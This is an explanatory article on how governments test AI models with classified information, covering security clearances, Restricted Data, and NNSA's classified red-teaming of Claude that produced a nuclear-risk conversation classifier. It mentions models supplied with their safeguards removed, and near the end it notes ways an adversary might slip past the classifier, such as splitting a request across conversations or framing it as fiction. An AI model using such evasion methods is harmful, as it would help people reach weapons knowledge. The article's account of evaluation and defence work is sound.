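# Security clearances and classified facilities in government testing of AI models

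## Clearances, secure rooms and the government bodies that test AI

Classified AI testing is government testing of artificial intelligence models that uses or produces official secrets. It mostly concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. Governments often already keep secret the facts that would show whether a model is dangerous in these areas. The people who run such a test need security clearances, a secure room and an approved computer. These requirements are much older than AI, and officials wrote most of them for paper documents, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies.

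An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as answering questions about producing a toxin or breaking into a practice network, and grade the results. The public version of a model can be a poor test subject because its developer has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show what the model can do. Developers therefore often supply government evaluators with a version whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI is an earlier name for NIST's AI testing center.

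### The testing bodies

That center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the change as leaving existing legal definitions alone for now. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by October 12, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so the center was probably renamed in the two weeks between.

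The new vocabulary can mislead readers of official documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. An "SI system" in a CAISSI document can therefore be any AI system, even a modest one. Federal websites still mix the two terms.

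CAISSI is the US government's main point of contact for AI companies that want their models tested. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. NIST's examples of the risks CAISSI will concentrate on are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They do not include nuclear weapons, which is unsurprising because so much of that subject is secret by law.

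The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It and the US center have tested models together, both before and after they changed their names. British staff get their clearances through a separate national vetting system.

Two older US agencies hold much of the secret knowledge that CAISI lacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and since June 2026 it has also had a formal role in AI policy. Under Executive Order 14409, it decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". The order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days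 before other partners get access, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

Most AI evaluation is unclassified. Developers test their own models before release, and university groups and nonprofits publish question sets that anyone can use. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. An unreleased model is commercially confidential, but that does not make it classified, and its developer can choose who sees it. NIST's announcement did not say how many of the evaluations involved classified information, but it did say that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments". Experts from other agencies can also take part in evaluations,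 and they give CAISI regular feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The center therefore has a route into classified work, although its published remit is to lead unclassified evaluations.

### Levels of secrecy and the need to know

The rules for most US government secrets come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed. It was still the governing text in August 2026, when the office that oversees classification described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. The order has three levels, which differ in the harm that an unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause":

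- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

An official with the authority to classify must make the decision and be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. The order doesn't specify how to distinguish serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, so the level depends largely on the official's judgment. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, it stays unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

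Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence material that agencies divide into compartments. It is not a fourth level above Top Secret, though people sometimes describe it as one. A person needs approval for each compartment in addition to a clearance, so two analysts with Top Secret clearances may be unable to read each other's files.

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level, if the work requires it. Under the White House order, a person must have a favorable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, says that nobody gains access solely because of an office, position or clearance. The need to know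 applies at every level, so a submarine engineer with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to read Secret test questions about nerve agents unless the work requires it.

Agencies must also establish that a person needs access to classified information before they start the clearance paperwork. This limits the number of people who hold secrets, but it makes it hard for a testing body to clear specialists it might need next year. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, will not process a contractor's clearance without authorization under a current contract. Foreign nationals cannot apply for an Energy Department clearance, regardless of their expertise.

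### Nuclear secrets and the Q and L clearances

Nuclear weapons information is classified under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. The act calls information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons Restricted Data and treats it as classified from the moment it exists, without any official having to decide that it is secret, even if it was produced outside the government. The category also covers the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons and the design of naval reactors, according to *Understanding Classification* (2012), a Department of Energy booklet for newly cleared staff. The booklet also describes a related category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and covers the military use of the weapons, including their number, location and explosive yield. Secrets that fall under the executive order alone are called National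 Security Information.

A classified document has both a level and a category. Two Secret documents may belong to different categories, such as National Security Information and Restricted Data, and the category affects who can read them.

The Energy Department has its own clearances for this material, Q (higher) and L (lower). It uses separate names because it is granting access to Restricted Data and to nuclear material itself, according to an archived explanation it wrote for applicants. Many of its documents also say "access authorization" where other agencies say "clearance". As a rule of thumb, Q corresponds to Top Secret and L to Secret. ClearanceJobs' *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023) traces this correspondence to a compromise over reciprocity, meaning one agency's acceptance of another's clearance. The government kept both sets of names and aligned the background investigations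 behind them.

The correspondence applies to the background investigation but not to the documents a person may see. *Access permitted under "Q" or "L" access authorization*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule for the nuclear industry, allows a person with a Q clearance to see Restricted Data at both the Confidential and Secret levels. A person with an L clearance may see Secret National Security Information, apart from intelligence and cryptographic material, but only Confidential Restricted Data. An evaluator with an L clearance could therefore grade a model's answers about, say, Secret weaknesses in a power grid, but not its answers about Secret features of a warhead.

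L clearance probably doesn't cover Secret Restricted Data because "Secret" marks more sensitive information in this nuclear category than it does elsewhere. According to a guide that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online, the damage that justifies marking Restricted Data as Secret is about the same as the damage that justifies Top Secret for other information.

Q and Top Secret are also only loosely equivalent. The Energy Department can grant ordinary Top Secret and Secret clearances as well as Q and L, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. § 1016.3 Definitions* lists them as separate designations. Even a Q clearance does not give access to everything in the nuclear category. The department sorts weapon data into numbered "Sigma" groups, each open only to people approved for it. In the scheme that FAS reproduces, Sigma 1 covers how thermonuclear weapons work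 and their complete designs. A Q clearance alone may therefore not allow an evaluator to read the questions in an AI test.

### Four permissions

Besides clearances for people, a classified test needs separate permissions for the employer, the room and the machine. These four kinds of permission are easy to confuse, partly because two of them have "clearance" in their names.

| Permission | Applies to | What it settles |
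|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | A person | Whether this person may receive classified information up to a given level |
| Facility clearance | A company or other contractor | Whether this organization may hold classified contracts |
| Accreditation | A room or building | Whether this space meets the security standard for a given level of classified work |
| Authorization to operate | A computer system | Whether this system may process information of a given level |

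Different officials may approve the person, the room and the server, on different evidence. At Sandia National Laboratories, for example, the laboratory requests a person's clearance, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) or the FBI investigates, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decides whether to grant it. Sandia learns the result but not the reasons. None of these steps involves inspecting a room or a server.

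A facility clearance is a judgment about an organization, but the term causes the most confusion because it seems to refer to a building. A company can hold one without having a room fit for classified work, and occupying an accredited room does not entitle a company to a classified contract. Rooms for SCI have to meet a separate standard. A room or building accredited for handling SCI is called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, and a room approved for Secret documents does not automatically qualify as one.

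Computers need their own rules because they can copy and transmit what they hold. The White House order has one provision on the storage, reproduction and destruction of classified information in general and another on the information systems that process it. Those systems must keep unauthorized people out and preserve the integrity of the data. For ordinary classified office work, this might mean an approved desktop computer and an approved network. For an AI evaluation, the model also has to run on the approved system, and the largest models require a great deal of specialized hardware.

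Suppose a chemist works for a contractor that the government has hired to test a new model. The chemist has a Secret clearance and a need to know, the contractor has a facility clearance, and the room is accredited for Secret work. But the server holding the model is not authorized to operate at the Secret level. The classified test cannot begin, because typing a Secret question would put classified information on an unapproved machine. Sending the question to the developer's ordinary servers would be worse, because it would also expose the information to staff without clearances. Until the server is approved, the chemist can test the model only with unclassified questions.

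## What makes an AI evaluation classified

An AI evaluation becomes classified when some part of it contains or reveals an official secret. That part may be the question, the answer key, the grader's judgment, the model's reply or the final result. One such part is usually enough to require running the test in an accredited room, even if everything else in it is public.

### How secrecy enters a test

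The questions in an AI evaluation can reveal sensitive information even without the model's answers. If government examiners ask about one obscure step in making a nerve agent, anyone who reads the question can infer that officials think the step matters. A few hundred such questions would show what the government is worried about. Classified questions also may not be entered on most computers. In a March 2026 notice, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) told agency staff not to enter classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment not accredited for such material, which rules out developers' public services.

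The answer key to an AI evaluation is secret when only a government knows the answers. States that once built chemical or nuclear weapons ran experiments that few outsiders could repeat, and their records may show which of several published methods work. An examiner needs those records to judge whether a model has picked the right method.

Many tests have no fixed answer key, because the model writes a long answer and an expert grades it. An expert without access to secret records can check the answer against the published literature, but not against what happened when a weapons program tried it. If the expert does have access, the grade may disclose the secret. The Energy Department's regulation on nuclear secrets, eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data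 in the open literature. If such a person gave nine out of ten to a model's summary of published speculation about warheads, a developer who saw the grade would learn that the speculation was roughly correct.

A model's reply can be classified even if the question was harmless. This is the hardest case to plan for, because evaluators learn that the reply is classified only after it appears.

Results can be sensitive too. Obama's Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that matter to national security. If a model breaks into a replica of a government network, a full report of the test describes a vulnerability in the real one. A pass mark may be secret because it would show adversaries how much capability the government considers dangerous. One example is the secret threshold for "covered frontier models", a term that Executive Order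 14409 does not define, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit for government records.

### Secrets made from public facts

Under classification by compilation, officials can classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if it reveals something that the separate facts do not. Courts have also accepted a related idea, the mosaic theory, which takes into account other information that an outsider could combine with the facts. Training slides from the Department of Justice give the example of an official deciding whether to release a log of dated tracking numbers, each containing a geographic abbreviation. Neither the numbers nor the log is classified, but a reader who combined them with public information might be able to infer something damaging.

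The nuclear regulation distinguishes two ways of combining facts. In classification by association, two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when combined in a specific way. In classification by compilation, a large number of similar items gain value from their selection, arrangement or completeness. A trained classifier can apply an existing guide to a compilation of Restricted Data. If no guide covers it, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides.

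Language models make this old problem more pressing because they combine scattered facts quickly and with little effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) lists the experts' concerns, including a model that gathers public data about a nuclear plant's layout, operations and suppliers and infers where the plant is weak. Openness about civilian plants may have been less risky when people had to request records and compare them by hand.

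Some evidence suggests that models can already do this kind of synthesis in other military fields. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in US arms export rules. The testers put plain questions to models from four leading US developers, without trying to get around the safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably fall under export controls in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody built the equipment to check the answers, so the test does not show that they were accurate. Export-controlled information is also not the same as classified information, although both sets of rules can cover an answer assembled from public sources. Although the test was private and unclassified, the institute withheld the equipment categories to avoid giving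 others a guide to evading the rules.

### Restricted Data and model outputs

Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons are the strictest case because all of these problems apply to them at once. The regulation presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, weaknesses of US weapons and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. It presumes that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of production processes are unclassified. A test question therefore tends to become classified at about the point where it is specific enough to be useful.

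The model's reply raises a legal problem specific to nuclear information. Ordinary classification covers only government information, so a commercial model's description of a chemical weapon for a private customer isn't classified, even if it matches a secret file word for word. Restricted Data, the nuclear category, has no such limit, so a model could in principle produce some without having seen any. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

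Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* applies the doctrine to AI by analogy with a 1979 case, *United States v. Progressive*. The journalist Howard Morland had used interviews and public material to write a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that much of the science was public but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." The court temporarily blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for a bomb could likewise be Restricted Data even if every fact in them came from a public source. They suggest that the weights of an open model, the downloadable numbers that make it work, might be born secret if users could extract nuclear information from them. For a closed model that the developer can filter, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

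The regulation presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director of the Office of Classification decides, so classification is less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests. The director must consider, among other things, whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would cast doubt on the classification system, and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private information generated outside a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register.

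The government seems to classify privately generated information in this way only rarely. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, first described SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, as the only case, but issued a correction after the department's head of classification recalled at least one other, which also involved laser enrichment.

The same model reply may therefore have a different legal status depending on where it is produced. If a developer's employee gets a weapon design out of the company's own model, the design is arguably private information that the Secretary has not yet classified. In a government test, it is probably information produced for the government, and the presumption of secrecy applies immediately. The Constitution may limit the government's power over private outputs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably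 protects text that people create with language models, and that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, which courts allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The *Progressive* injunction does not bind other courts, so the question remains open.

Evaluators cannot wait for a court ruling, because the regulation requires anyone holding material that might contain Restricted Data to protect it at the highest classification level it might have until a trained person reviews it. If no existing guidance fits, the material must be treated as at least Secret Restricted Data in the meantime, and the Office of Classification has 90 days to make an initial determination. A serious test on weapon design therefore has to start on a classified system, since nobody can predict which of the model's replies will need one.

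Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that there is much to protect. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. This argument works well against the fear that a model will recite a secret document, but less well against the fear that it will work out a secret itself. Morland and John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976, both drew on interviews and public material. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified Phillips's work. Testers without access to secret weapon data will struggle to determine whether a design of that kind would explode.

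### Chemical, biological and cyber tests

Chemical and biological tests usually contain fewer secrets. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information about weapons of mass destruction, so questions and answer keys may be classified if they draw on old weapons programs, intelligence about other countries or gaps in a country's defenses. But much of the underlying science is in open journals, and for grading many questions, a doctorate matters more than a clearance. A private model's reply starts out unclassified, but officials could classify a reply they obtained in their own test because the government would then have produced it.

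The Frontier Model Forum found that the main obstacle to acquiring a nuclear device is getting the nuclear material, whereas in biology and chemistry it is easier to identify knowledge that is harmful in itself. A model's answers can therefore contribute more directly to harm in biology than in nuclear weapons, although less of the relevant biological knowledge is secret.

Cyber tests often don't need a secret answer key, because a computer can check whether an attack works. *CyberDualEval* (2026) has 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities, each with three phases, for a total of 1,290 test items. The model analyzes the flaw, demonstrates that it is real and then writes a working attack. A smaller set includes environments that run the model's code, and a researcher without a clearance can grade it as reliably as an intelligence officer can. A cyber test can still be classified because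 of its target or its result. The question itself is secret if the test uses an unpatched flaw that an intelligence agency is keeping for its own operations, and a successful attack is secret if the target is a copy of a military network.

### One test item in two versions

Suppose an imaginary industrial process, Process P, often fails at its fourth step. Textbooks list three methods for that step, A, B and C. Years ago a government program tried all three and found that only B works in large batches, for a reason that is still secret. An examiner could write the same test item in two ways.

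| | Unclassified version | Classified version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is step four for, and what are the known methods? | Large batches keep failing at step four. Which method should the operator use, and why? |
| Answer key | A, B and C, from textbooks | B, with the reason from government records |
| Grader | Any qualified chemist | A cleared chemist with a need to know |
| Computer | The developer's ordinary servers | A system authorized for the secret |
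| A high score shows | The model knows the published literature | The model can get a user past the real obstacle |
| A high score cannot show | Whether the model would choose the method that works | Whether the user could carry out the advice |

A fluent model that recommended method C would score well with an uncleared grader and badly with a cleared one. A model that guessed would name B, the correct answer, a third of the time, so the examiner has to grade the reason as well or use many such questions. The unclassified version is still useful, particularly when the score is low, because a model that cannot list the three methods is unlikely to know which one is best.

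A private tester can ask an AI model which method works, because the tester has no secret to reveal. Grading the answer is the difficult part. The tester could do it by trying the methods in a laboratory, but that would be slow, and for a real weapon it would be dangerous and probably illegal.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that tests of dangerous capabilities identify the bottleneck a model removes for a particular kind of attacker, compared with the tools the attacker already has. In Process P, only the classified version of the test does this. An uncleared tester may not know that step four is the bottleneck.

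### The claim that only governments can run these tests

UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published when Britain set up its testing institute that November, argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because such evaluations need access to very sensitive knowledge. It also said that developers' own tests had no common standard, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that an examiner should be free of commercial pressure. These further points support government testing but do not justify preventing others from testing. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which had begun testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting, made a narrower claim, calling itself "uniquely situated" for such work, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

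The British claim is too broad as worded. Private groups run many tests on subjects that bear on national security, and some produce results a government would want. It would be more useful to ask how much these groups miss without classified information.

Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, are the cheapest substitute, but they have well-known defects. *SciHazard* (2026), itself a public benchmark, criticizes earlier ones for testing factual recall more than realistic misuse. It also finds that automated graders often lack expertise and judge scientific answers by their surface wording. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question separates strong from weak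 candidates. They found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models. A harder group of tasks still does, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk.

Trials with human participants come closer to measuring what officials care about, which is whether a person can do more with the model than without it. Wang, Donoughe and Michael, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. These gains may not carry over to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory and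 found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But its method needed no state secrets, and it tested whether people can carry out a model's advice in a laboratory, which a secret answer key cannot do.

Even for nuclear risks, classified testing has partial substitutes. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops said it was hard to make progress on weapons without highly classified information, so the group turned to the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants, where it hopes to design tests that use no sensitive information. Governments can also write down part of what they know in a form they can share. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, and the company used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test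 cases.

A more modest version of the British claim still holds. Only governments and the people they clear can grade an answer whose correctness depends on a secret. This applies to much nuclear weapons testing, some chemical and biological testing, and cyber tests against secret targets.

### DualChem

DualChem is the most direct attempt to put government knowledge into an unclassified test. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, published it on October 28, 2026. It came out of a research agreement that Scale and CAISSI signed in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, a Scale executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Government specialists also advised on the scope and question categories, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). Chemists then wrote 600 questions on topics such as molecular design,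 synthesis and purification, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them.

Each question is deliberately ambiguous and could come from a student with a failed experiment or from someone making a weapon. The test measures whether the model answers correctly and whether it notices the risk. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This commercial confidentiality serves one of the purposes of classification and costs far less.

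Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. The models often answered questions they recognized as dual-use. Sehwag reports that recognizing a risk was only weakly connected to refusing, and that models and experts agreed only weakly on how serious each risk was.

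These numbers show that models help trained chemists with the kind of chemistry a weapon maker would also need, but not how far a model would take someone toward a weapon. The human participants already had chemistry degrees, so the results provide little evidence about complete beginners, and a better score on written tasks is not the same as a successful synthesis. There is no published score at which the government would start to worry. As in Process P, a DualChem question can establish that an answer is good chemistry by open standards, but not that it solves a problem an actual weapons program could not solve, unless the solution is already public.

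### Starting with unclassified tests

Evaluators can reduce the need for clearances and secure rooms by giving every model an unclassified test and running a classified one only if the score is high. Many more people can work on the first stage, and outside researchers can repeat it. Cleared specialists also don't have to examine models that lack textbook knowledge. A high score can justify action before any classified testing. Anthropic, for example, tightened its safeguards as a precaution when its own tests could no longer rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons of mass destruction.

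The main objection is that the unclassified test may measure the wrong thing. If it covers steps one to three and the secret bottleneck is step four, it can miss a dangerous model. Cleared experts could correct the choice of topics, as government specialists may have done for DualChem, but they must not reveal why a topic matters. In nuclear work, they also cannot confirm that a published answer is right.

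Saturation is also a growing problem. A screening test saves effort only if some models fail it. If nearly every new model scores high on the easy questions, as Ellison and colleagues' results suggest for much of biology, nearly every model goes on to the classified stage. Evaluators can use harder questions, but harder and more specific questions are more likely to involve secrets.

The government's early access to a model under Executive Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days. If officials wait for a high screening score before looking for cleared staff and an approved server, that access may end before the classified test starts. The staff and server therefore have to be ready in advance, so screening saves some of the cost of running classified tests but little of the cost of keeping staff and a server available.

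On balance, the two-stage approach suits chemistry, biology and most cyber testing, provided that cleared experts help choose the topics and sometimes give a low-scoring model the classified test anyway, to check that the screen works. It works poorly for nuclear weapon design, because an unclassified test must either stay so general that a high score means little or risk the model producing Restricted Data on a computer not authorized to hold it.

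## How the US nuclear agency tested Claude on a classified system

The fullest public record of a classified AI test concerns Claude, a family of language models made by the US company Anthropic. NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear risks on a Top Secret computer system in April 2024, and the work led to a safeguard that Anthropic began using in 2025. Most of the public information comes from Anthropic, which has described the procedure but withheld the nuclear findings.

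### Moving the model to the secrets

NNSA's experts could not send questions that drew on Restricted Data to Anthropic's ordinary servers, so Anthropic placed a copy of the model in a Top Secret cloud that the Energy Department already used. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic's existing cloud partner, helped set it up. According to Axios, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) in a top secret environment. Using an existing system probably saved months, because a new one would have needed its own authorization to operate.

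According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the formal partnership began in February 2024. NNSA started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, about six months before President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and others to test AI in classified settings. It then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, in a pilot program due to run until February 2025.

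A model on a closed system stays the same until someone brings in a newer one. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes a year of risk testing across four model releases, while the public accounts of NNSA's pilot name only two models. The classified work may have been slower than the company's own, or NNSA may have tested other models that were not made public.

### What each side could see

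Government staff did the red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Anthropic says this was because nuclear weapons information is sensitive. In biology, Anthropic's own staff and contractors do much of the equivalent work, and they study failed attempts to write better prompts. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic ran no internal tests. NNSA gave Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", according to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

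An Anthropic employee without a security clearance might therefore have learned that the model scored worse than its predecessor, or that a certain type of request needed attention, but not which question Claude had answered or whether the answer was right.

| Material | NNSA's testers | Anthropic's uncleared staff |
|---|---|---|
| Questions put to the classified copy | Yes | No |
| Claude's replies to those questions | Yes | No |
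| High-level scores and guidance | Yes | Yes |
| List of nuclear risk indicators | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial test prompts and their labels | Yes | Yes |
| Real users' conversations | No | Some, when monitoring for misuse |

This arrangement protected the secrets, but it also separated the people who knew what a dangerous answer looks like from the people who knew how to get the best out of the model. If an NNSA physicist asked a clumsy question and received a vague reply, an Anthropic engineer might have known that a different prompt would get a much better answer, but the engineer could not see the exchange. Anthropic tried to help by explaining the testing methods it used for other weapons, which NNSA adapted to nuclear ones. That would have helped NNSA plan the tests more than it helped NNSA notice when a particular question had gone badly.

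NNSA may also have had to work with a version of Claude that refused dangerous requests. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions without those safeguards for its own biology tests, but it does not say in its short descriptions of NNSA's work whether the agency had one.

### A list that NNSA could share

After about a year of testing, NNSA had useful findings that Anthropic could not read, so the agency drew up a less secret list of nuclear risk indicators. These are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, NNSA wrote the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared". It is unclear from this wording whether the list was fully unclassified.

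Officials have long done this with other secrets. Intelligence agencies put a "tear line" in some reports. The text below it is a less sensitive version that can go to readers with lower clearances or none. Under Obama's Executive Order 13526, classifiers must also prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level where practicable. The writer keeps what the recipient needs to act and removes whatever would reveal a source, a method or a technical fact.

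A nuclear finding is often nothing more than a technical fact, so the writer has to replace it with a different kind of statement. Suppose the imaginary Process P tends to fail at step four, where only method B works. A tester might find that Claude recommended method B and gave the right reason, but nobody could send that finding to an uncleared company. An indicator could instead describe the user's behavior, such as "asks for help with repeated failures at step four". This leaves out method B but reveals that step four is difficult. A safer indicator would be "asks for detailed troubleshooting of any step in Process P", which reveals almost nothing but also flags more students and historians.

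The agency therefore gives up precision to maintain secrecy. Secrecy also limits Anthropic, which doesn't know why an indicator is on the list. If users start asking about a new technique, Anthropic's staff can only guess whether it belongs to the same family as the listed ones, and they have to ask NNSA to be sure.

Still, a list like this gives developers information they often lack. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to understand how harm could occur, design good tests and decide how much risk is too much. Its nuclear security experts can describe credible threats without giving sensitive details, and it wants more such exchanges.

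### Building and checking the classifier

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign, much as an email filter labels spam. It can do this in real time.

NNSA and Anthropic then had to find out whether the classifier worked. NNSA's real test questions were classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated these from examples NNSA supplied, making some harmful and others harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked that the labels were the expected ones. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

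Checking labels was probably the most valuable thing the warhead design experts did at this stage, though it was a modest job for them. An uncleared company that writes an alarming-sounding prompt cannot easily tell whether a weapons specialist would find it alarming.

The published results were:

- The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and missed 5.2%.
- It flagged none of the harmless prompts.
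- It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the harmful conversations that the classifier had missed as harmless ones it had flagged, and now carries a correction.

These figures also imply the rough mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if a share *h* of the prompts was harmful, the overall error rate is 0.052 × *h*. That rate was 0.038, so *h* is about 0.73. A set of 300 prompts would then include about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier would have missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

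### What 96% accuracy means for real traffic

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas the great majority of people who mention nuclear subjects to a chatbot are presumably students, journalists, engineers or worried citizens. This difference matters because accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and benign conversations. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, a program that labeled everything benign would be 99.9% accurate without detecting any harmful conversations.

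The more important unknown is the false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags. It was zero in the test, but 80 harmless prompts are too few to show that it is close to zero in general. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of such prompts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 80.

Small differences in this rate have a large effect. Suppose users hold 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. At the tested detection rate, the classifier catches 95 and misses 5. The number of false alarms depends on the other rate:

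| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | 2.5% |

The figure of 100 harmful conversations is invented, and the true number could be much lower. In that case, false alarms would make up an even larger share.

The same announcement reports that the classifier flagged some legitimate conversations when Anthropic tried it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, although Anthropic took the absence of false positives in testing to suggest that it would not. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which reviews many flagged conversations together, then recognized them as harmless. This design is sensible, since a false alarm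 does little harm if a second check removes it before anyone acts. But the performance of the whole system also depends on that second check, and the 96% figure covers only the classifier.

The evidence on conversations the classifier missed is weaker. Anthropic's own red-teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier caught them. This was a fair test of whether the classifier worked at all, but a weaker test of whether it could be evaded, because the red-teamers had no reason to disguise their questions from a filter they didn't know about. A determined adversary might spread a request over several conversations or present it as fiction. Anthropic reported that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no error rates for that traffic. Someone with enough nuclear knowledge to recognize a problem would have to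 examine a large sample of the conversations the classifier had passed to measure how many it missed.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, whose background is in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise was largely for show. The AI Now Institute reports that Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a "magic trick" and "security theater". Khlaaf argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier had nothing to guard.

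One reply is that a model might piece together a weapon design from public information, as the student John Aristotle Phillips did on paper in 1976.

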